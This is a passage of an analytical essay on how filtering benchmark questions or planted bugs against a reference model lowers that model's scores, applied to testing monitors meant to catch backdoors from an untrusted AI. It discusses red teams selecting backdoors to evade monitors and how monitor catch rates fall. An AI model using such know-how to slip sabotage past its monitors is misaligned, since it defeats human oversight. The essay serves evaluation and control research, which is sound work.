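On the unfiltered MNLI questions, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, filtered the set, none scored above 45%. Scores on SNLI also fell to just above chance. The fall was smaller on the two multiple-choice datasets, where most models stayed far above chance whichever model filtered the questions. Phang and colleagues suspect that the simple classifiers were worse at identifying easy questions there because those datasets were harder for the models to begin with.

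Stronger filters generally produced lower scores, but the weakest models scored slightly higher on three of the datasets as the filter got stronger. This may be because a weak filter keeps questions that crude rules of thumb get wrong, and other weak models rely on the same rules. A strong filter can answer those questions, so it removes them.

Almost every model fell in the rankings when its own base model filtered the test set, usually by several places, and none rose. The only models that didn't fall were among the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. But a small loss in score can cause a large drop in rank. The seven best models on the unfiltered MNLI questions were within 1.7 points of each other, so a loss of two points would have moved the best model from first to seventh.

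An experiment by Le Bras and colleagues on SNLI gives a rough idea of the penalty in points. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. They used slightly different versions of ESIM, an older and weaker model, as a filter and as a model to be tested.

| Tested on SNLI | No filter | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
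| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Every filter lowered every score, and even the weakest filter lowered the strongest model's score by 13.7 points. RoBERTa's lead over BERT was 9.6 points on the set filtered by BERT and 5.6 on the set filtered by RoBERTa. The choice between these two filters therefore changed the gap by four points, while the models lost between 21 and 34 points. Some of that loss came from smaller training sets, because Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training questions too. This effect was probably minor, since randomly cutting the training set to the same size lowered RoBERTa's score by only about four points.

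The model rankings in Phang and colleagues' study were unstable even when they excluded cases where a model had filtered its own test. After the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the sentence-pair datasets, so a few questions could change a model's rank. Scores in this range are also noisier. On 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a score near 40%, compared with 0.9 for a score near 90%, and filtering increases the error further by leaving fewer questions. Phang and colleagues accept that noise may explain much of the reshuffling. On the multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed well above guessing, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Filtering a test too heavily can evidently make it less useful for comparing models.

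People also disagreed more about the questions that survived filtering, and the disagreement grew as the filter got stronger. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test question, and the datasets' creators had kept it only if at least three agreed. Agreement was high on the questions that AFLite dropped in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. Human scores in the table also fell, from 88% to 78%. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggested that filtering with several models might reduce the penalty on any one of them, but it would not solve this problem, because all the filters tended to keep disputed questions.

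### Questions written to defeat a model

AFLite can only choose among existing questions. In other studies, people wrote new questions and tested them against a model as they worked, which is closer to a red team reworking its backdoors. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset this way in *Adversarial NLI*. They gave each writer a passage and asked for a sentence with a given relation to it, such as contradicting it, that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after every attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. At least two other people had to confirm the right answer before a question entered the test set.

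The writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. The next table compares the two models after training on the same two ordinary datasets. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI questions | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
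| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scored 0.0% by construction, because it was the model the writers had faced. The later rounds are more informative, because the writers faced several RoBERTa models in turn, with different random starting points and more training data than the RoBERTa in the table. Those models scored 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3. The RoBERTa in the table also did worse than BERT on these rounds, although it did better on ordinary questions. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses shared by models of that class.

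Phang and colleagues tested a wider range of models on the same questions. On rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa-large again scored well below chance (about 33%), most other models scored close to chance, and the largest DeBERTa models scored above it. If the questions had only been too hard for RoBERTa-large, it should have scored about 33%. A score well below that means it consistently chose particular wrong answers. Faulty labels can also push a good model below chance, but they should then have lowered the largest DeBERTa models' scores too.

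Confirming the answers was essential. Other people failed to confirm 38% of the apparent model errors they checked in the first round, and about 51% in the second and third rounds, when the model was better. Bad questions became a larger share of the apparent errors as the model improved, just as inert backdoors become a larger share of a pool when a good monitor filters it.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found a similar trend in AdversarialQA, a collection of questions about short passages. Writers marked the right answer in the passage, and a question counted only if the model's answer overlapped too little with theirs. They wrote a separate set of questions against each of three models, which were, from weakest to strongest, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Three other people then tried each test question. All three failed to give the expected answer to 12% of the questions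 written against BiDAF, 15% of those written against BERT and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues removed these questions, but people still scored lower on the remaining ones when the model had been stronger. Phang and colleagues saw signs of an extra penalty on the reference model here as well, though their 18 models included only two of the three reference models.

### Recent benchmarks that keep what frontier models fail

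Developers of newer benchmarks filter with much larger models because many older tests are now too easy for the best systems. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 questions by academic experts. Contributors first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more versions of o1 if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could qualify if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. About 13,000 questions passed in more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers then revised them and chose the best.

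The same four main models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1) when Phan and colleagues ran them on the finished exam. The researchers attributed the nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers, though revisions made after the check could have contributed. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, so it had no visible advantage from being left out of the filtering.

A newer model, o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the questions without images, compared with 7.8% for o1. The gap could mean that o3-mini was more capable or that the filter had penalised o1. A penalty should have lowered o1's score in every subject, but o3-mini's lead came mostly from mathematics (18.6% to 7.4%) and physics (15.3% to 6.9%), and o1 was ahead in the humanities (8.8% to 5.2%). This points towards a real difference in ability, although o3-mini could have been too weak in the humanities to benefit from o1's penalty there. Phan and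 colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between scores so close to zero.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) used a looser rule. Its 23 reasoning tasks were made difficult enough that two reference models scored below 70% on each, and the difficulty mostly carried over to other models. A high-effort version of o3-mini exceeded 70% on four tasks, DeepSeek R1 on three, and the other models on none. This is fairly weak evidence of shared difficulty, because a model can score below 70% and still do far better than the reference models.

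*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) filtered one of its tests with models other than the ones it compared, to avoid penalising the latter. It kept factual questions that five open-weight models had all missed, then evaluated commercial models on them. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific assistants, used a more lenient filter and removed a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered it correctly. *EuroExec* (2026), a set of business decisions, used two models from different families and averaged five passes, so a question was less likely to get in because of one unlucky answer. But its question writers also used the scores to revise their drafts, so the filter influenced the wording of the questions as well as their selection.

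*MedPRMBench* (2026) includes a test closer to monitoring, in which models look for errors that the developers planted in medical reasoning. The developers picked 700 hard cases from 6,500. They required that GPT-4o-mini had failed the original medical question in all eight tries, and their other conditions favoured errors that were less severe and did not change the final answer. Nine frontier models scored only 1.5 points lower on the hard cases, on average. However, GPT-4o-mini's failure to answer a question is weak evidence of whether it would have spotted the planted error. Selecting on a loosely related task may have little effect on a monitor's score, even when the selection rule seems strict.

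These benchmarks also contain faulty questions. *ARCH-B* (2026) ran four models on 2,200 automatically generated questions, and all four failed 147. It treated these as possibly difficult, ambiguous or invalid and checked them by hand, along with 866 others that only one or two models had answered correctly. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later estimated from audits that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam.

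*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine cases from six physics benchmarks in which frontier models had lost marks. Errors in the benchmarks caused 63% of these cases. If a developer used such models to filter those benchmarks and kept only the questions the models failed, most of the resulting test could be defective.

### Hard for every model, or hard for one

A filter could be selecting questions that are hard for all models or questions that are hard for the reference model in particular. The experiments show both effects, and shared difficulty is usually the larger one. In Le Bras and colleagues' table, a model with a different design lost most of the points that the reference model lost. Filtering with weak models also made tests harder for strong models, and people's scores fell too. But shared difficulty can't explain why models dropped in the rankings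 specifically on tests filtered by their own base model, or why RoBERTa did worse than BERT on questions written to fool RoBERTa.

Some of the apparent shared difficulty must come from bad labels, because every model that answers a mislabeled question correctly is marked wrong. ANLI is better evidence than most of these tests because people had confirmed its answers. BERT still scored below 30% on the ANLI questions written against RoBERTa. Not all of BERT's drop from its MNLI score came from the selection, since ANLI's passages were longer and harder, but the questions were clearly difficult for BERT as well as RoBERTa.

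### Applying the results to backdoors

The order of these effects is more useful to a developer testing monitors than their size. Backdoors selected against a reference monitor will probably be harder for other monitors to catch too, and hardest for the reference monitor and models closely related to it. Changing the reference model's prompt or training it a little more is unlikely to turn it into a held-out monitor. Phang and colleagues found the penalty even though they had trained the filtering and evaluated copies separately, and Nie and colleagues found it in a RoBERTa model trained on different data from the RoBERTa models the writers had faced.

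The size of the fall is much less likely to carry over. A model that guesses on MNLI gets a third of the questions right, which sets a floor for its score, while a monitor that flags 1% of programs at random catches only 1% of backdoors. Falling from 90% to 40% on MNLI removes about 88% of a model's advantage over guessing. If a monitor with a 90% catch rate lost the same share of its advantage, it would catch about 11%. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a score of 40% on a filtered language test doesn't indicate how low a catch rate could go.

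Monitors' catch rates could also fall less than accuracy did in Phang and colleagues' study. The models in that study had trained on thousands of similar questions, and AFLite removed some of the clues they had learned. A monitor that works from a prompt, without training on similar backdoors, has fewer such clues for filtering to remove. Its errors are also easier to confirm, because a validity check can settle whether a backdoor works, while people can disagree about whether one sentence implies another.

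AFLite also removes easy questions regardless of the correct answer, while selection against a monitor usually filters only the programs with backdoors. Accuracy on these tests doesn't depend on a threshold like the monitor's, so none of these experiments can show how many of the missed backdoors a developer would catch by lowering that threshold.

Most importantly, nobody wrote the questions in MNLI or Humanity's Last Exam to get something harmful past a reviewer. The ANLI writers were the closest to adversaries, but they saw the model's probabilities after every attempt and had a fixed number of tries. An untrusted model in deployment would usually get less feedback than that, and might know far more about code than those writers knew about RoBERTa. We can't tell from the language experiments which of these differences would matter more.

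## Bugs planted in code and checked against a critic model

OpenAI ran a similar exercise on code, in which contractors planted bugs and made them trickier when a language model spotted them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used these bugs to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of errors in code. CriticGPT was meant to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI used their ratings to train ChatGPT, so a rater who missed a bug could end up rewarding it. The exercise wasn't a test for sabotage, but the contractors worked much as a red team would, with the critic in place of a monitor.

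The CriticGPT study is now outdated as a measure of how well models find bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer and reports that CriticGPT, which the company had designed for simpler tasks, was not suitable for deployment. But the CriticGPT study is still the closest documented case of people selecting code flaws against a detector.

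### How the contractors worked

Each item started as a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, typically a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of Python. In what McAleese and colleagues call tampering, a contractor edited the code to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, the original function returns a list of n separate empty lists, while the contractor's version returns a list of n references to the same empty list, so changing one entry changes them all.

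The contractor then ran a critic on the edited code and was supposed to plant a trickier bug if the critic caught the first one. OpenAI asked contractors to confirm that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The rule is also fairly lenient. Applying it to the earlier made-up pool of easy and hard programs lowered the catch rate only from 60% to 43%.

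Those figures apply only to filtering, but the contractors were reworking their bugs. A contractor who had read the critic's comments on a first attempt knew what it had noticed and could plant something different. This could make the selection stronger than the rule suggests, while the lack of enforcement would make it weaker. McAleese and colleagues do not report catch rates for the contractors' first drafts, which would have helped to show which effect was larger.

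OpenAI also replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection. Contractors planted many of the bugs against ChatGPT as the critic and many others against an early version of CriticGPT. Nie and colleagues kept their ANLI rounds separate, so readers could see how a model did on questions written against another model. OpenAI merged its batches into one large training set, and McAleese and colleagues do not report separate results for each critic the contractors faced.

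The test bugs came from the same process as the training bugs. The final CriticGPT had not screened them, but it started from the same pretrained model as the critics that had. This similarity pushes its catch rate down, because contractors wrote the bugs to fool those critics. Its training pushes the rate up, because it included thousands of lines of code that contractors had altered for the same purpose.

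The planted bugs also differ from model-written backdoors in that human contractors wrote them and they did not have to pass any tests. As a next step, McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs, partly because those bugs might look more like a model's ordinary mistakes.

### Harder than naturally occurring bugs

McAleese and colleagues report that checking bugs against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find. If the check had only selected for one model's blind spots, the bugs would not have become harder for people to find. However, the team gives no figures for this, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the selection.

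The paper compares the planted bugs with naturally occurring ones, which were mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and people who reviewed the code were less likely to write a complete critique of it. Screening against the critic may not explain these differences, because the natural bugs had also been selected. Each was a mistake that a rater had already caught and explained clearly. Natural bugs that people had missed could have been much harder to catch.

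Another OpenAI experiment suggests that people did miss many natural errors. The company ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

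A critic can also fail to help people spot natural mistakes, which nobody planted. OpenAI sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from each pair without running the code, and an early critic did not help them significantly. The solutions had not been checked against the critic, but the problems were so hard that finding a correct solution took many attempts.

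*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's chance of catching a bug depends on whether people have already caught it. The researchers collected 1,000 natural bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these before the faulty change was merged, and the rest were found afterwards. The researchers asked models to review the original changes and counted a catch if the bug was among a model's five most important comments.

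| Reviewing model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

All ten models did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed than on bugs they had caught, by 15 to 23 percentage points. So models tend to miss the same bugs that reviewers do. But part of the gap may come from how the researchers collected the bugs. They took the caught bugs from review comments. They found the missed bugs by tracing later fixes back to the change that last touched the faulty lines, which can identify the wrong change. When they checked 40 bugs by hand, three were not valid test items. If all three were missed bugs, roughly 15% of that group would be invalid, which could account for most of Opus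 5's gap but only about half of Opus 4.8's.

Yang and colleagues also note that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5. The human figure doesn't measure how good the reviewers were, because the set was built so that people had caught half the bugs before merging and missed the other half.

Planted bugs can be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), models reviewing hardware designs missed 9 of 504 simple planted errors and 28 of 504 real ones, and *Bigger Isn't Always Better* also reports much better results on planted bugs than on real ones. Neither set of planted bugs had gone through a check like OpenAI's. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's bugs were unusually hard because of the check, or because the contractors were told to be subtle, than because the bugs were planted.

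### Test sets made of bugs that a reviewer has found

A later OpenAI test selected bugs in the opposite way. Trębacz and colleagues tested how the new reviewer's catch rate depended on how much computation it could use. They built the test set from comments that an earlier generation of reviewer had made on OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed, so a related model had already caught every bug in the set at least once.

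Keeping only the programs that the monitor caught tends to raise its catch rate. If researchers do this with the made-up pool after one reading, three-quarters of the remaining programs are easy ones, and the monitor's catch rate on a fresh run rises from 60% to 75%. A new reviewer's catch rate would also rise if that reviewer found the same programs hard.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their test set contains only issues that people had already identified. Because it leaves out every bug that the earlier reviewer missed, it can't be used to estimate how many bugs the reviewer misses overall. It can still show whether a reviewer gets worse with less computation, which is how they used it. They found that the catch rate fell faster on code written by OpenAI's own model than on human-written code.

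### Bugs caught and false claims

CriticGPT writes text instead of returning a suspicion score, so the researchers defined a catch by "critique-bug inclusion", which means that the critique points out a particular bug they specified in advance. A contractor read the description of the bug, then rated the critique from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included) without knowing who or what had written the critique.

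This standard is stricter than the one for flags, because a critique that points to the wrong line gets no credit, whereas a monitor can flag a backdoored program over a harmless oddity and still be credited with catching the backdoor. Contractors also agreed with each other more on this question than on vaguer ones, such as whether a critique contained nitpicks.

By this measure, both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. The contractors had selected the bugs against models, so if the selection hurt either group more, it should have been the models. This makes the models' lead more convincing than it would be if the bugs had been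 selected against people.

The comparison between ChatGPT and CriticGPT is harder to interpret. A rough extrapolation suggested that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did. But contractors had selected many of the bugs for being hard for ChatGPT to catch, which may explain part of that factor. The bugs they selected against early CriticGPT could have offset some of this bias.

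A critic can also easily raise its catch rate by making more claims. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more nitpicks and more hallucinated bugs (problems that did not exist). Models that hallucinated more often also tended to catch more real bugs. The researchers therefore asked contractors whether each critique contained a false claim or a nitpick, as well as whether it caught the specified bug.

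The researchers used a search procedure to control the trade-off between catching bugs and making false claims. For each program, the model generated 28 candidate critiques. A second model, trained to predict human ratings, scored each one, and the procedure added a bonus for every passage of code the critique highlighted. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but contain more false claims, so raising the bonus works much like lowering a monitor's threshold. At the setting the researchers mainly used, critiques highlighted four passages on average.

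The rate of false claims per critique differs from a monitor's false positive rate, because a critique can correctly identify the planted bug and also invent another one. To measure the false positive rate, the researchers would have had to count how often the critic raised an alarm on programs without bugs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) credits McAleese and colleagues with showing that a critic that raises more issues loses precision, and it reports false positive rates alongside catch rates in its own comparisons of code auditors.

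The study's best-known percentage, 63%, is how often contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's on code with natural bugs. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), attributes this partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems. The figure isn't a catch rate either, because a critic could win more of these comparisons without catching more bugs.

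### Bugs that a second kind of detector missed

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. The classifiers were trained on pairs of good and bad programs, including many from other sources, and estimated the probability that each program was good. This was partly to check that the contractors hadn't left obvious traces. If a very small model could recognise tampered code, a critic might do well by noticing signs of editing. Small classifiers did poorly at the task, and larger ones did steadily better.

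The researchers then examined the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. In general, the classifier's scores did not predict the critics' performance especially well. Because critics so often caught bugs that the classifier missed, McAleese and colleagues concluded that training a classifier was not enough to draw out all of a model's knowledge about the code.

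This serves as a small experiment on whether bugs selected to evade one detector also evade another. The critics caught about half of the bugs that the classifier was most confidently wrong about, even though both were large language models that OpenAI had trained on planted bugs. If exactly the same bugs had been hard for both, the critics should have missed nearly all of them. Assuming that the contractors judged the catches correctly, at least 54% of these cases contained a real bug, so at most 46% were inert.

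But the 54% can't show that the two detectors' errors were independent without the rate at which the same critics caught planted bugs in the other 90% of cases. If that rate were also 54%, the classifier's errors would not have predicted which bugs were hard for the critics. If the critics caught 80% of all planted bugs, their catch rate would have been about a third lower on the cases the classifier got most wrong, which would suggest that, to a fair extent, the same bugs were hard for both. McAleese and colleagues do not say which critics the 54% refers to or give a matching rate for the other cases.

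The detectors also had different tasks. The classifier had to give a single judgment on whether the program had been altered, and might have relied partly on how natural the code looked. A critic had to find the bug and could list several possible problems. Two monitors that give suspicion scores to the same programs would be more alike, so their misses would probably overlap more. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. If the critics made more false claims than the classifier, some of their extra catches came from a lower threshold for reporting problems.

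The pool was also unusual because contractors had already checked the planted bugs against a critic. This probably lowered the critics' catch rate, even before accounting for the classifier's errors, and may have changed how strongly the two detectors' misses were correlated. A cleaner test would use unscreened bugs and set both detectors to the same false positive rate.

Small bug detectors in older work also had both shared and model-specific weaknesses. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) describes BugFarm, a method for planting bugs meant to be difficult for a given model. The paper recommends running BugFarm separately for each model, but reports that other researchers could reuse many of the bugs already produced.

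### The cost of training on selected bugs

OpenAI used the planted bugs mainly to train critics, and they worked well for that. In automated evaluations with GPT-4, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check it against.

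The version of CriticGPT without the search procedure compared more favorably with ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. The researchers attribute this to its greater caution about making claims and to its having had less training than the production version of ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training. So the training helped with natural bugs, but less than the results on planted bugs suggest.

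A monitor trained on a red team's backdoors could develop the same gap. If the red team rarely writes a certain kind of backdoor, the monitor may learn to ignore that kind. Testing it on more of the red team's work would barely reveal the problem, because that kind is rare there too. The developers would need backdoors from another source to find it.

McAleese and colleagues could not separate the effect of selecting the bugs from the effect of planting them. Later research suggests that either can cause problems. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing software and collected the bugs the agents introduced by accident. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. The researchers argue that deliberately planted bugs do not reflect how software normally goes wrong. *RXSynth*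 (2026) describes earlier work in which artificial bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones were more useful than a larger, unfiltered set.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) came closer to isolating selection. Choi, Kaya and colleagues trained one model to both plant bugs and fix them. After planting a bug, the model tried four times to repair it. It earned a reward for planting the bug if an intermediate share of the repairs succeeded, and a penalty if all or none did. Like OpenAI's one-in-three rule, this reward favours bugs that a model handles correctly only some of the time, but here the selection continued throughout training and adapted as the model improved.

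The planted bugs became harder, and the model got better at fixing them. But its performance on bugs from more realistic sources improved at first and then fell back, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. The tests could confirm that a planted bug broke the program, but not that it resembled a mistake anyone would make. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for planting bugs similar to those in a reference collection of 900, and added bugs from that collection to the repair training. The two changes together raised the average repair rate across four realistic sources from 29.1% to 36.1%. Either change alone raised it by less than two percentage points.

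Using a set of bugs chosen in advance also has a disadvantage. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one that kept planting new bugs as it learned. OpenAI replaced the contractors' critic twice, which was a slower way to keep the bugs difficult for the current model.

These studies trained models to repair bugs, which is easier than monitoring in one respect. Choi and colleagues told their model that the program was faulty and showed it the failed tests, while a monitor has to judge programs that pass all their tests. Their correction would also be hard to copy because it requires a collection of bugs from the sources that matter in practice, and a developer worried about backdoors is unlikely to have many confirmed examples that a model planted on its own initiative.

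## Planted defects that were not selected against the reviewer

Without catch rates for the contractors' first drafts, the nearest comparison for OpenAI's screened bugs is flaws that nobody screened against a model. Several 2026 tests seem to include such flaws, but each test needs checking for hidden filtering. All of them left out some items, often because the code didn't compile or a comment gave the answer away. Those exclusions are harmless here because they didn't depend on whether a reviewer had missed the items.

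### Backdoors in compiled programs

BinaryAudit, a benchmark run by the software company Quesma, is the closest of these tests to a backdoor test. To build it, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) took open-source network software, such as a web server and a program for remote logins, added backdoors by hand and compiled the result into machine code (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*). An AI agent receives the compiled program and standard reverse-engineering tools, but no source code. In most tasks, the agent has to decide whether the program contains a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that contains it.

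Grabowski and colleagues do not describe testing any backdoor on a model before including it. They made little effort to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled human analyst could spot them fairly easily. They did exclude Go programs because the free analysis tools handled them badly, but this exclusion, if anything, made the test easier.

Quesma's results page for the benchmark, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists 33 tasks and 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest detection rate, 49%. Gemini's false positive rate on clean programs was 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest effort setting detected 46% with no false positives, but the test is so small that this is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. Even if all 33 tasks had been clean programs, zero false positives would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 9%. Quesma can add models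 to the page at any time. Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the best current models probably detect more than 49%.

A catch rate of 49% on fairly obvious backdoors shows that a test can be hard without any selection. Compiling a program removes most of the names and structure that make source code readable, and the agent has to find perhaps a dozen lines among hundreds or thousands of functions. The reviewer's settings also matter. GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% of the backdoors at its ordinary setting and 46% at its highest, a bigger change than the fall from 60% to 37.5% that one round of filtering caused in the earlier made-up pool.

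In some misses, the model found the right code but misjudged it. In one task, Opus 4.6 found the function with the backdoor and saw that it ran system commands, but decided that this was a normal feature of the software without checking where the commands came from. BinaryAudit counts this as a miss, but a monitor that gave suspicion scores might have given the program a middling score, and a lower threshold would then have flagged it.

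Grabowski and colleagues also report that models claimed to find a backdoor or another problem in clean programs 28% of the time. They thought a practical detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, since nearly all software is safe.

### Hardware bugs that no reviewer had screened

*RTLReviewBench* tests models on code that describes electronic circuits. Each of its 114 pairs has a specification, a correct module and a buggy one. The reviewing model sees the specification with one of the two modules and must judge whether that module is correct without running it. People planted 17 of the bugs, and the other 97 are mistakes that models made when writing code.

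Those 97 come from *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* by Zhu and Ranawat (2026), who collected model-written circuits that compiled but failed a simulation test. They did not use a reviewer's verdict to choose the circuits, so the main set was not selected against the reviewer. However, it contains only bugs that a simulation could detect, and a backdoor would pass the simulation test.

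Eleven of the 12 models in *RTLReviewBench* missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Together, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs, or about 5.5 false rejections per miss. GPT-4.1 caught slightly more of the bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5 (98.2% compared with 96.5%), but it flagged 59% of the correct modules, while Haiku flagged 1.8%. Even Haiku's false-rejection rate would be far too high for monitoring traffic like Anthropic's internal coding sessions.

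The benchmark also has a "Hard" subset, which, unlike the full set, was selected using the same reviewers' errors. It contains the 22 pairs in which at least six of the 12 models misjudged one or both modules. The next table gives the same verdicts for the full set and the subset.

| Model | Catch rate, all 114 pairs | False positive rate, all 114 pairs | Catch rate, 22 hard pairs | False positive rate, 22 hard pairs |
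|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 81.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% | 95.5% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 100% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 77.3% | 77.3% |

Haiku missed four of the 114 bugs in the full set, and all four are among the 22 in the hard subset. Its catch rate is almost 15 points lower on the subset only because the same four misses are divided by fewer bugs. Llama's catch rate is slightly higher on the subset because most of its misses were on bugs that the other models had caught.

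The false positive rates changed more than the catch rates did. An error on either module could put a pair in the subset, and most errors were false rejections. On the hard pairs, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama flagged correct modules exactly as often as buggy ones, so their flags gave no information about which module was buggy. Selection against a monitor usually leaves the honest programs unchanged, but a filter that keeps or drops whole pairs can also raise the false positive rate.

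Three of the models also judged every module five times with some randomness. GPT-5.4's majority verdict was wrong on 38 modules, and on 28 of those it was wrong all five times. Haiku's majority verdict was wrong on nine modules, and only two of those were wrong all five times. Selecting modules that GPT-5.4 misjudged once would therefore collect mostly errors it would repeat, while the same selection with Haiku would collect more errors made by chance. This is only rough evidence about missed bugs, because 34 of GPT-5.4's 38 errors were false rejections.

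### Six bugs that were not bugs

*RTLReviewBench* originally had 120 pairs. An audit after the models had run found six in which the supposedly buggy module did the same thing as the correct one and had failed its test only because of how the simulator handled timing. These six pairs made up 5% of the set but accounted for 59 of the 118 recorded misses. All 12 models had rightly called one of the six modules correct.

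This is a real example of the problem with inert backdoors. If someone had built a harder test from the misses before the audit, half of those misses would have involved modules with no real fault. Three of the six faulty pairs also accounted for all the apparent misses on bugs from one code-writing model. Most reviewers had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of that model's bugs, which looked like a blind spot.

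Removing items after seeing the results is a form of filtering, and here it roughly halved the overall miss rate, from 8.2% to 4.3%. The removal is defensible because each pair was dropped because of a fact about the circuit, and the paper reports results with and without the six pairs. But a reader who knew only that the researcher had dropped the items behind half of the misses would be right to be suspicious.

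Simulation errors of this kind can be common. Zhu and Ranawat used simulation and formal proof to check 158 attempted repairs by GPT-5.5, two for each of 79 faulty circuits. Of these, 47 failed the simulation, but the proofs showed that 39 of the 47 were equivalent to the correct design. Nearly all of the disagreement came from how the simulation treated the circuit's starting state. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) likewise found that many hardware tasks that models consistently failed were flawed.

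### Reviewers that reject correct code

High false positive rates also occur outside hardware. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The models saw one solution at a time and had to decide, without running it, whether it met the written requirement. Jin and Chen took the tasks and bugs from existing benchmarks and do not report using a reviewer's verdicts to choose which bugs to keep.

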